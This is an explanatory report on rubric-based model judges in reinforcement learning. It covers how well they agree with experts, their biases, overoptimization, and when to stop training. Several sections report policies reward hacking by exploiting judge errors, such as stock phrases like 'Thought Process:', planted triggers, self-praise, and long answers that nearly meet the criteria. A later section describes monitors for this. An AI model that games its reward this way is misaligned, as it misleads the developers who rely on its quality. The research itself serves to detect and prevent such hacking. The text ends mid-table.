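It is also doubtful that model graders generally match physicians. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, tested its graders on 52 of the original English cases. They reached a balanced F1 (calculated much like macro-F1) of 0.667 to 0.674 against the physicians, while the physicians reached 0.728 against each other. In *RubricBench* (2026), people and a Gemini model used the same human-written rubrics to choose the better of two responses. The people were right 92.0 per cent of the time and the model 83.0 per cent.

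The comparison also depends on who the human graders are. *Rubricon* (2026) reports that on 367 criteria from ProfBench, a benchmark that requires professional knowledge, non-experts agreed with experts 64.0 per cent of the time (kappa 0.281), while GPT-5 mini agreed with experts 72.5 per cent of the time (kappa 0.455). A model that outperforms non-expert graders may still fall well short of experts.

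Some developers use human agreement to set a pass mark for the judge. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians marked responses to 159 questions. The judge passed if its macro-F1 reached the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95 per cent confidence interval included the physicians' average. The second condition is easier to meet on a small test, because fewer questions give a wider interval.

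### What a larger judge gains

Larger judges usually agree better with people, but a good rubric can make up for much of the difference. Gunjal and colleagues tested this on about 3,000 HealthBench prompts. They paired each physician-approved answer with a version they had deliberately made worse, and asked judges of different sizes to rate both from 1 to 10. Every judge picked out the better answer more often when it had a rubric, and the smallest judges gained most. Rubrics written without a reference answer helped less. Differences introduced on purpose may be easier to spot than those between rollouts from the same policy, so the test could overstate how well small judges would do in training.

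Gunjal and colleagues also trained policies with several of these judges. The policies scored between 0.250 and 0.279 when the judge had rubrics, and between 0.220 and 0.254 when it didn't. Without rubrics, the policy trained with Qwen-7B-Instruct as the judge scored lowest. Adding rubrics raised its score by 0.047, to about 0.267, which is higher than any policy scored without them. The researchers say rubrics made judge size matter less, but the spread of scores only narrowed from 0.034 to 0.029.

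*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares model judges with people on 940 criteria and reports a threshold at around 30 billion parameters. A judge with 7 billion parameters reached an F1 of 0.81 and a kappa of 0.58, and one with 30 billion reached 0.90 and 0.74. Judges of 30, 120 and 235 billion parameters had kappas between 0.74 and 0.80, and the paper concludes that further increases in size make little difference.

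The F1 of 0.90 does not mean 90 per cent agreement. If it covers only the verdict "met", even a poor judge could score high. The judge in the table that always returns "met" has an F1 of 0.89 on that verdict. The kappas are better evidence that the 30-billion-parameter judge is reliable on these criteria.

Their own training results do not show the same levelling off. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base with four different judges and tested the resulting policies on HealthBench. The policy trained with Qwen2.5-7B as judge scored 60.3, compared with 62.3 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, 66.2 for gpt-oss-120B and 66.4 for Qwen3-235B-A22B. Going from 30 to 235 billion parameters added 4.1 points, about twice the gain from 7 to 30. They chose gpt-oss-120B for their main runs because the largest judge was several times slower and raised the score by only 0.2 points.

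A threshold of 30 billion parameters doesn't hold across model families either, since Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed with Mahmoud and colleagues' panel far less often than the smaller GPT-OSS-20B did. Reliability also depends on how the verdict is obtained. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that classifiers reading the internal activations of models with about 1.7 billion parameters judged fixed responses better than the models themselves did in writing.

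### Easy and disputed criteria

*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on criteria about following instructions, such as whether a response keeps to a requested format or topic. To collect criteria that models find hard, the team had four models judge whole checklists and discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. The four models then judged each remaining criterion separately. If they now agreed, the criterion went into the easier set. If they still disagreed, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 judged it, and if those two agreed, their verdict became the label and the criterion went into the harder set.

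This left 2,034 easier and 1,452 harder criteria. The table gives balanced accuracy for a selection of the judges.

| Judge | Easier criteria | Harder criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.2% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76.6% | not tested |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.7% | not tested |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.9% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% |
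| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 63.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not tested | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | not tested | 72.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not tested | 83.0% |
| o3 | not tested | 84.8% |

Within a model family, size helped a great deal. Llama gained 19 points from 8 to 70 billion parameters, although the two models come from slightly different releases. But the newer Qwen3-8B beat Qwen2.5-32B, which has four times as many parameters. A developer using an older judge may gain more from a newer model of the same size than from a larger one of the same age.

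Judges' accuracy on the easier criteria was a poor guide to their accuracy on the harder ones. Qwen3-235B and gpt-oss-120b scored almost the same on the easier set but 12 points apart on the harder set, where judges ranged from 55.65 to 84.81 per cent. Gupta and Joshi report this range for 18 judges, but only 12 of them were tested on the harder set. At 55.65 per cent, a judge credits a met criterion only about 11 percentage points more often than an unmet one.

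Results on the harder set are weak evidence of error rates on ordinary rubrics, because the set contains only criteria on which several models had already disagreed. The top of the ranking is also uncertain, because the highest-scoring judge, o3, helped set the labels, and people agreed with only 85.0 per cent of the labels in a sample of 160 criteria from both sets. Models released after early 2026 may do better.

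Some judges have weaknesses that an overall score hides. GPT-4o was right on 61.3 per cent of criteria about the order of items, compared with 94.7 per cent for gpt-oss-120b. Pan and colleagues suggest leaving format checks to ordinary programs, and Li and colleagues do this for criteria such as word count.

Criteria that call for an opinion are harder to automate. In *Autorubric*, a software toolkit for rubric-based judging, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash grade long research reports. The two judges agreed on 78.5 per cent of criteria (kappa 0.53). They disagreed on 27.9 per cent of criteria about critical analysis, but 14 to 15 per cent of those about listing items or about depth.

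Model judges may also be bad at identifying faults. Li and colleagues got a HealthBench score of 66.2 with positive criteria alone and 63.2 after adding penalties for faults. They attribute the drop to the judge's low accuracy on negative criteria.

### Leniency and other biases

Bias, unlike random error, pushes verdicts in one direction or favours a feature unrelated to the criterion. The most common bias in judges is leniency. When Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, its scores were on average 0.170 too high on a scale from 0 to 1.

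GRPO would cancel this out if the judge raised the score of every rollout in a group by the same amount. The grades for the research reports suggest that the amount varies. Gemini 3 Flash scored OpenAI's research system 0.15 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, Google's 0.12 higher and xAI's 0.04 higher. A similar difference between two rollouts for the same prompt would change their advantages.

These figures also bear on self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour text from its own model or developer. OpenAI's system gained more from the change of judge than Google's, whereas one would expect Google's to gain most if Gemini 3 Flash favoured it. A comparison of three systems can't rule out self-preference, though. *JHealthBench-L* guards against it by reporting a second grader's ranking whenever the grader and a tested model come from the same developer. In training, all the rollouts come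 from one policy, so a preference for its general style mostly cancels out. The bias matters if some rollouts resemble the judge's own writing more than others.

Length varies within a group, so a bias related to length doesn't cancel. In the chatbot test, one criterion was whether the response was too short, too long or about right. Gemini 3 Flash identified 70 per cent of the responses that were too short but only 14 per cent of those that were too long. Failing to notice padding is different from preferring long responses, but a policy could exploit either by writing more.

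Position bias occurs when a judge comparing two responses, or choosing from a list of options, favours one because of where it appears. Judging one response at a time removes the bias from comparing responses. For lists of options, Rao and Callison-Burch shuffle the order and tie each score to the option itself. They tested shuffling and other corrections on three judges from different families, and the effects varied too much for them to recommend one combination for all judges.

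A judge may even accept a response with no content. According to Gupta and Joshi, Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that judges could accept single symbols and stock opening phrases as correct answers to questions with a known solution. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted them 80.6 per cent of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8 per cent and GPT-4o 14.6 per cent. Both open models have around 70 billion parameters, so size alone did not prevent the error.

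### Many criteria in one call

Judging a whole rubric in one call gives the judge less to read, but it can change the verdicts. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, using 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Six judges, including GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, checked 500 conversations against each rule separately and against all the rules together. The researchers repeated every call five times to average out random variation.

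Depending on the judge, between 64.9 and 78.9 per cent of the rules had a significantly different violation rate when the judge saw the full set instead of one rule alone, and almost all of these changes were towards leniency. Liao and colleagues give an example in their summary of the work. A model told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks, without mentioning a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke the rule on regulated advice when it saw that rule alone, but found no violation when it saw the whole set.

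The presence of other rules changed how the judges applied each rule. When the judges had to give a verdict on every rule before the overall one, the overall verdict almost always followed from the individual ones.

Liao and colleagues also count how often the verdict on the whole set of rules conflicts with the separate verdicts. This happened in roughly 10 to 30 per cent of conversations with two rules and 40 to 80 per cent with 57 rules. Some of that increase would occur even if context had no effect, because a violation in any separate call counts as a violation of the set. If each separate call had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, 57 calls would produce at least one in 44 per cent of conversations. The rule-by-rule comparison doesn't have this problem, so it is the stronger evidence.

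The experiment has no correct answers to check against, so the lenient verdicts may be right. A judge that sees only "be concise" may be too strict with a response that needed to be long. Pan and colleagues did compare both methods with reference labels. When the judges explained each verdict, GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy was 82.2 per cent with separate calls and 70.4 per cent with whole checklists, and Qwen2.5-32B's was 77.4 and 69.9 per cent. But the test favours separate calls, because they kept only criteria on which models disagreed in whole-checklist calls and labelled them using separate judgements. The gap is probably smaller on an ordinary rubric.

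Requiring a verdict on each rule in a combined call does not reliably bring a judge's verdicts closer to those it gives in separate calls. It did so for three of the six judges, including GPT-OSS-120B, but made two less consistent, including Claude Haiku 5.5. Developers who run the judge on their own server can often use separate calls instead, because with prefix caching the judge processes nearly as little text as in a combined call. The choice is harder with a commercial service that limits requests, though combining may do less harm with rubrics of seven or eight criteria than with a set of 57 rules.

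### From wrong verdicts to wrong rankings

The policy learns from differences in reward, so the practical question is how often wrong verdicts put two responses in the wrong order. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria of equal weight and one response meets one more of them than the other. The judge gets each verdict wrong with probability e, independently of the rest. Errors shrink the average measured gap from 1 criterion to 1 − 2e, and the 20 verdicts add random variation with a standard deviation of √(20e(1 − e)). The normal approximation then gives:

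chance of the right order ≈ Φ((1 − 2e) / √(20e(1 − e)))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With 10 per cent errors, the fraction is 0.8 / 1.34, or about 0.60, and the chance is 72 per cent. With 5 per cent errors, the chance is 82 per cent.

These figures count a tie as half right. Calculated exactly, a 10 per cent error rate produces the right order 60 per cent of the time, a tie 24 per cent and the wrong order 16 per cent. Halving the error rate to 5 per cent more than halves the frequency of the wrong order, to 7 per cent.

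A judge orders two responses much more reliably when the difference between them is bigger. If the responses are three criteria apart, a judge with a 10 per cent error rate orders them correctly about 96 per cent of the time. The same judge may therefore work well early in training, when rollouts differ widely in quality, and poorly later, when they are more alike. Human graders would struggle with small differences too. In *JHealthBench-L*, two physicians' scores for the same case differed by 0.235 on average, which is more than two criteria on a rubric of ten.

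The calculation also shows that a judge with higher raw agreement can be worse at ranking responses. Of the two judges in the first table, the lenient one agrees with the experts slightly more often overall. But when one response meets eight of ten criteria and another meets seven, the lenient judge orders them correctly about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the even-handed judge.

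If errors are independent between runs, a majority vote over three runs cuts a 10 per cent error rate to 2.8 per cent and raises the chance of the right order from 72 to 90 per cent. If the judge misreads the same criterion in the same way each time, three runs cost three times as much and the chance stays at 72 per cent. Developers can check which case is closer to theirs by running the judge twice on responses that experts have already marked. At a 10 per cent error rate, voting will remove most of the errors if the two runs agree about 82 per cent of the time, but very few if they agree about 98 per cent of the time.

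## What training against a weak judge does to the policy

A test on fixed responses measures a judge's mistakes once. During training, the policy keeps changing in response to the judge's verdicts, and the judge's mistakes change with it. If the mistakes are random, the policy mostly learns more slowly. If the judge consistently overrates responses with a certain feature, such as a stock phrase, the policy can learn to produce that feature.

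### Random errors and repeatable ones

From the 58 studies in their survey, mostly in mathematics, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. The effect of random errors is fairly easy to predict. A judge marks an unmet criterion as met at its false credit rate, and a met one as met at 1 minus its false rejection rate. The difference between the two is:

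J = 1 − false credit rate − false rejection rate

GRPO compares rollouts only with others in their group, so the policy learns from this difference. If J is 0.5, meeting a criterion raises the expected reward by half as much as it would with a perfect judge. Of the invented judges in the previous section, the even-handed one has a J of 0.70, while the lenient one has higher raw agreement but a J of only 0.375. When J is zero, the verdicts carry no information, and when it is negative, they reward the policy for failing the criteria.

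Policies can tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions. J was only 0.2, but accuracy rose from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent, compared with 75.9 per cent when all the rewards were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30 per cent, so J doesn't predict the result for every policy. False credit also seems to do more harm than false rejection. In code experiments by Rad and colleagues, the final score was 20.8 without errors. With a J of 0.3, it was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false credit.

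Repeatable errors can do far more damage than a fixed test suggests. Suppose 2 per cent of rollouts contain a certain phrase, and the judge credits an unmet criterion whenever the phrase appears. On all other rollouts, its false credit rate is 3 per cent. A test before training would show an overall rate of about 5 per cent. But rollouts with the phrase score higher than others in their group, so each update makes the phrase more common. Once it appears in 90 per cent of rollouts, the false credit rate is about 90 per cent, although the judge hasn't changed.

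Egashira and colleagues, whom Gupta and Joshi also cite, produced this effect deliberately in arithmetic tasks. When they made the checker accept any answer containing the trigger word "python", the policy's final accuracy was 0.6 per cent instead of 85.6 per cent. When the trigger was an answer that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3 per cent. A trigger that worked only half the time didn't cause this damage, because the policy didn't learn to use it. The damage depended on how much reward the trigger brought and how often the policy already produced it before training.

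The same thing happens with errors that nobody planted. Zhao and colleagues trained a policy against a judge that accepted stock opening phrases, and 94 per cent of its outputs became "Thought Process:". But a policy doesn't exploit every repeatable error. C. Zhang trained a policy on programming tasks whose tests accepted some incorrect code. The faulty tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on other tasks hardly changed.

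A judge can also become less accurate because the responses get better. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, the share of wrong answers that a model rejected fell from 68 to 17 per cent as the model writing the answers became stronger. That comparison was made outside training, but a policy that improves during training would pose the same difficulty. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that the errors that matter most occur among the best responses, where a judge has to tell the excellent from the merely great.

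### How soon a policy finds a bias

In most training runs, nobody knows the judge's biases in advance. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore added a known bias in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following and medical prompts. One Qwen3.5-27B judge scored each response against the rubric, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the response had a chosen feature, which was one of certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format. They compared the scores with and without the bonus to see when the policy began to pursue the feature at the expense of the task.

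Six of the eight runs ended in reward hacking, which began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. In the other two, the policy may have produced the rewarded feature too rarely for training to reinforce it. Anyone comparing judges in 100-step trial runs would have seen hacking in only two of those six runs.

The policy began exploiting a bias sooner when the favoured feature was more common in good responses. On the instruction-following prompts, hacking began at step 116 for the favoured words, which were slightly more common in successful responses, and at step 478 for self-praise, which was more common in unsuccessful ones. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because ordinary training makes the features of good responses more common even without a bonus.

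Some of the policies ended up worse than before training. The medical policy that learned to praise itself scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus. When the bonus rewarded favoured words or blessings instead, the medical policy improved a little, but less than it would have without the bias. The bonus was large, since a rubric score above 0.5 already counted as success. A policy would probably take longer to find the weaker biases of an ordinary judge.

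### How far training can go before quality falls

Quality often rises for a while before the exploitation of errors outweighs real progress. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with conventional reward models. They let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human judgement. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, most of which they used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each of the smaller models and tracked its score from the large one, which they called the gold reward. It followed this formula:

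gold reward = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the distance the policy has moved from its starting point, measured as the square root of the KL divergence, which reflects how much the probabilities of the policy's responses have changed. In these experiments, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. α determines how fast quality rises at first, and β determines how sharply it then falls. α hardly depended on the size of the reward model, but β fell steadily as the reward model grew.

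Setting the derivative to zero shows that the gold reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals β × d. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, for example, the reward peaks at 1.36, at a distance of 2.72. If a larger reward model lowers β to 0.4, the peak reward rises to 1.79, at a distance of 4.48. So a 20 per cent cut in β lets the policy move 65 per cent further before the gold reward declines, and raises the peak reward by 32 per cent. In both cases, the policy loses its entire gain if training continues to about 2.7 times the peak distance.

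Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to the policy moving towards responses unlike those the reward model had been trained on, where its score was a poor guide to quality. Random noise alone would not produce this decline. If a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and the noise has a quarter of the variance of quality, then on average 80 per cent of any gain in the score is a gain in quality, so more optimization still improves quality.

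They also tried a policy with 6 billion parameters. It started out better and gained less, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance. Another calculation, which they did not test, suggests that replacing the reward model during training would help. If a developer trains a new one for each of k equal stages, the final gold reward rises by β × d × log k, as long as α and β stay the same.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fits methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 experiments varied the amount of preference data but did not yield an explicit law for its effect.

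Size was a good guide in 2022 because the reward models shared an architecture and training data, but it is a poor guide to ready-made judges from different families. Mahmoud and colleagues found a gap between Qwen3-30B-A3B and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B in science as well as medicine. On scientific criteria, Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed with the panel 67.5 per cent of the time and GPT-OSS-20B agreed 90.8 per cent of the time.

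### Scale AI's comparison of two judges

In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested how a better judge affects training with rubrics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical and 19,806 scientific prompts. In each domain, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B, with all other settings the same. Both judges are older than the best models of late 2026.

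GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the three-model reference panel on 92.1 per cent of criteria in both medicine and science, while GPT-4o-mini agreed on 82.9 per cent in medicine and 75.8 per cent in science. The two judges scored closer together on a separate test against human experts. GPT-4o-mini's macro-F1 was 0.763 on medical responses and 0.745 on scientific ones, while GPT-OSS-120B and the members of the panel reached about 0.80 on both. A developer who saw only the scores against human experts might have expected the choice of judge to make little difference.

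Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues collected the policy's responses to 300 test prompts in each domain. They took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science, with no upward trend.

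Requiring all three panel members to reject a criterion makes these figures conservative. But part of the rise under GPT-4o-mini may reflect chance rather than growing exploitation, because some criteria switch from unmet to met by chance between checks, and these make up more of the new credits as real progress slows. The rewards are clearer evidence. In the medical run, GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising until about the end, while the panel's average rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then fell to 0.360 by step 450.

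HealthBench, which was not part of the training data, shows the same split. The table gives the medical policies' scores on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, graded by GPT-4.1.

| Training step | Judge: GPT-4o-mini | Judge: GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 50 | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 300 | 0.282 | 0.317 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

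The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain. The paper reports a loss of 25 per cent, but its scores give 19 per cent. For the first 50 steps, GPT-4o-mini worked as well as GPT-OSS-120B, and at its peak the policy had made three-quarters of the gain achieved with GPT-OSS-120B. Much of the damage therefore came from training for too long, which a developer could avoid by stopping earlier.

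A larger policy did not prevent the exploitation. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run under GPT-4o-mini with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. Both earned higher rewards from the panel but, as before, the share of new credits that the panel rejected started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points.

They trained only one policy for each combination of judge, domain and policy size, so their confidence intervals reflect the choice of test prompts but not the randomness of training. That randomness can be large. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Li, Wu and Liu in which 5 of 10 runs with the same judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Exploitation grew under GPT-4o-mini in both domains and at all three policy sizes, so the growth is unlikely to be due to chance. The step at which quality peaks is much less certain.

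### What the judges credited by mistake

Across the four main runs, the judges credited 53,447 criteria that the whole panel rejected. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe the reason for each mistake and sorted the descriptions into three groups of similar size. One of their medical criteria can illustrate all three. It requires the response to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass in pregnancy and that this dilutes the blood.

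In 36.0 per cent of the mistakes, the response met only part of the criterion. For example, it might compare plasma with red cells but not mention dilution. In another 34.6 per cent, the judge credited something the response left unstated. A response might call mild anaemia normal in pregnancy, for instance, without explaining the cause. In the remaining 29.4 per cent, the response came close to the subject but made a different or vaguer claim, such as that pregnancy affects the blood.

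GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. The policy wrote more and more text that nearly met the criteria, and its medical responses became 4.1 times as long under GPT-4o-mini and 2.8 times as long under GPT-OSS-120B. Filtering out suspicious phrases would do little to prevent this, because the policy doesn't seem to rely on one trick like opening with "Certainly".

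### Knowing when to stop

The training judge's scores were still at or near their highest when training ended, so they could not be used to decide when to stop. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) use a simple model in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* to explain how reward can rise while quality falls. Suppose the judge accepts a share p of all responses, and a share q of the accepted ones is wrong. The reward depends only on p, but the share of correct responses is p × (1 − q). If p rises from 50 to 60 per cent while q rises from 20 to 40 per cent, the reward rises by a fifth and correct responses fall from 40 to 36 per cent.

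Errors that the judge accepts can also be self-reinforcing, because the more common they are among accepted responses, the more they contribute to the next update. This doesn't always lead to a runaway increase, since whatever makes correct responses more likely than rejected ones may also make correct responses more likely than accepted errors.

A developer could have a strong panel check the policy regularly, but that is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs only the policy and the rubric. It measures how differently the policy writes when it is given the rubric. Even the untrained policy scored 0.75 with the panel on medical prompts when its instructions included the rubric, compared with 0.25 when they didn't. Training should teach the policy to write as if it had the rubric even when it doesn't.

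To calculate the gap, they place the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample 10 responses to each of 300 prompts. The policy then computes the average log-probability per token of each response twice, once with the rubric and once without:

gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

If the averages are −1.2 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.3. A gap closer to zero means that the policy, when not given the rubric, has become more likely to write the responses it would write with the rubric.

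In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the gap came closest to zero partway through training and then stalled or widened, while with GPT-OSS-120B it kept closing until the end. It was always closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in panel reward. In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini at three policy sizes, stopping where the gap was smallest lost at most 0.13 percentage points of panel reward, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points when stopping where the judge's score was highest.

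The signal can't be reliable in every case. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor is guaranteed to find accepted errors from the training record alone, even if the record includes every response, verdict and probability. The record would look the same whether the accepted responses were right or wrong, because training never uses that information. The proof assumes a fixed judge that accepts every correct response, but the problem applies more widely. They propose auditing some of the accepted responses for correctness and using the results to adjust the updates. In their experiments, this reduced accepted errors and increased correct responses.

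In practice, a monitor can still work if it has information beyond the training record. Wang, Hao and colleagues built a language-model agent that reads the prompts, responses and scores from a training run and looks for signs of hacking. According to Gupta and Joshi, it flagged all six hacked runs. Such an agent has some information about what makes a response good, but it may miss errors that it would make itself.

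### When the rubric leaves something out

GPT-OSS-120B largely avoided the growing errors seen with GPT-4o-mini, but an accurate judge can only apply the rubric it receives. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare medical responses from the original policy and the policy trained under GPT-OSS-120B. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubric, but the same models preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when they judged without it.

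The panel also rated the responses without the rubric, scoring several qualities from 1 to 7. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training.

The content of the rubrics may explain this. About 90 per cent of their weight went to things a response should contain, and less than 9 per cent to correctness or to things it should avoid. The trained policy satisfied 42.5 per cent of the first kind of criteria, up from 27.6 per cent, and slightly fewer of the second. Longer responses covered more of the required points but also contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this as a correlation because they didn't train a policy with differently weighted rubrics.

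The panel's preference for the original policy also depends on its instructions. When judging without the rubric, the panel had instructions to prefer a short, accurate response to a long one with several mistakes, which puts a policy that has learned to write at length at a disadvantage. On HealthBench's physician-written criteria, the trained policy scored much higher than the original. On HealthBench prompts, the panel without the rubric still rated the trained policy lower overall, but by only 0.24 points instead of 1.02. So the trained policy was more complete but less accurate, and whether it was worse overall depends on how much each matters.

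Even so, the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, was the better choice. The overall rating without the rubric fell by 0.95 points in medicine and 0.31 in science, compared with 2.26 and 1.65 with GPT-4o-mini. Removing the rest of the decline would take a better rubric, perhaps one that developers revise as new faults appear, because an even more accurate judge would still reward the same long answers.

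### Leaving out criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (2026), also from Scale AI, describes a way to limit exploitation without changing the judge. The method randomly leaves about 30 or 50 per cent of the criteria out of the reward. All rollouts for the same prompt lose the same criteria, so GRPO still compares them by the same standard. A variant drops criteria with related meanings together, which keeps the policy from earning the same credit through a similar criterion.

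The experiments covered policies with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and two pairs of benchmarks. Every 20 steps, both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family scored the policy. Without dropout, the training judge's score on unfamiliar tasks kept rising after the stronger judge's score had peaked. Dropout reduced this divergence, and the policy did just as well on the kind of task it had trained on. Its responses also stayed more varied late in training, while the ordinary policy's became more formulaic. Giving the criteria different weights instead of dropping some led to lower scores than ordinary training.

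Dropout reduced the decline after the policy's best score but did not raise that score, so a developer who already knows when to stop training may gain little from it. It may slow exploitation without removing the cause, because each criterion still counts in many of the steps and a judge that wrongly credits it will keep doing so.

Scale Labs, the company's research site, says that the method adds virtually no cost. It could even reduce costs if the judge gives a separate verdict on each criterion and skips the dropped ones. Dropping 30 per cent of the criteria would then mean 30 per cent fewer verdicts, and a developer could spend the saving on a stronger judge for the rest.

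## Judge size compared inside the training loop

A developer can measure what a larger judge contributes by training the same policy several times and changing only the judge. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, published in August 2026 by Fengyu Xie and colleagues at New York University and Yale, does this with unusually small judges. It compares Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and tests three ways of getting a verdict from each.

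### Three ways to read a verdict

In all three, the model first reads a question, a response and one criterion. In the usual method, it then writes its verdict, here 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and a program reads that verdict.

The second method needs no writing. Before a language model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Xie and colleagues end the prompt where the answer would begin and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No":

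margin = log P(Yes) − log P(No)

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−margin))

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the margin is 1.10 and the score is 0.75. A score above 0.5 counts as a yes. Unlike a written 1 or 0, the score also shows how close the decision was.

The third method, a linear probe, uses the model's hidden states. A hidden state is the long list of numbers that represents a token at a given layer of the model. The probe takes the hidden state of the last token in the prompt, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the response meets the criterion. Training changes only these weights. The method is based on the idea that a model's hidden states may contain information about whether a criterion is met even when its written answers are unreliable.

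The probe learns its weights from examples with known verdicts. For the probe that later supplied rewards, GPT-4o labelled 500 responses on a total of 3,766 criteria, for about $2.43. Once trained, the probe could judge any number of rollouts without further calls to GPT-4o.

Xie and colleagues first compared the methods on 300 science questions, each with a reference answer and a fixed response by Qwen3-4B. The rubrics came from Gunjal and colleagues' collection. The table gives each judge's macro-F1, with GPT-4o's verdicts taken as correct.

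| Judge | Written verdict | "Yes" and "No" probabilities | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

The judging method mattered more than model size. A probe on the smallest model agreed with GPT-4o more closely than the largest model's written verdicts did. Most of the errors in the written verdicts were false credit. These errors made up 33.7 per cent of the 1.7B model's written verdicts, compared with 6.7 per cent of its probe's verdicts. For example, one response said that stars get their energy by fusing hydrogen into helium, but the criterion also required an explanation that fusion converts mass into energy. The written verdict gave credit, while the probe and GPT-4o did not.

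The probe does better partly because it learned from GPT-4o's labels, which the other two methods did not. When Xie and colleagues trained the whole 1.7B model to write GPT-4o's verdicts, its score rose from 0.443 to 0.708, about two-thirds of the way to the probe's. The same training raised the 8B model's score only from 0.609 to 0.642. Probes are not always the best choice, however. On a second set of fixed responses, covering general questions with six criteria each, the 1.7B model trained to write verdicts was right on 90.2 per cent of criteria by weight, compared with 87.5 per cent for its original probe.

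Their accuracy also depends on which model's responses they judge. On the original responses, the 1.7B probe agreed with GPT-4o on 84.3 per cent of criteria. When Xie and colleagues added an equal number of responses from two other model families, Mistral and OLMo, agreement over the whole set fell to 74.6 per cent, so agreement on the new responses alone must have been about 65 per cent. A probe trained on a policy's early responses could similarly lose accuracy as the policy's training continues.

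### The policies that each judge trained

Xie and colleagues then used five of these judges to train Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on 1,600 science prompts. At each step, the policy wrote four responses to each of eight prompts. After 800 steps, GPT-4o scored the resulting policies against the rubrics for 100 held-out questions.

| Training judge | Policy's score | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
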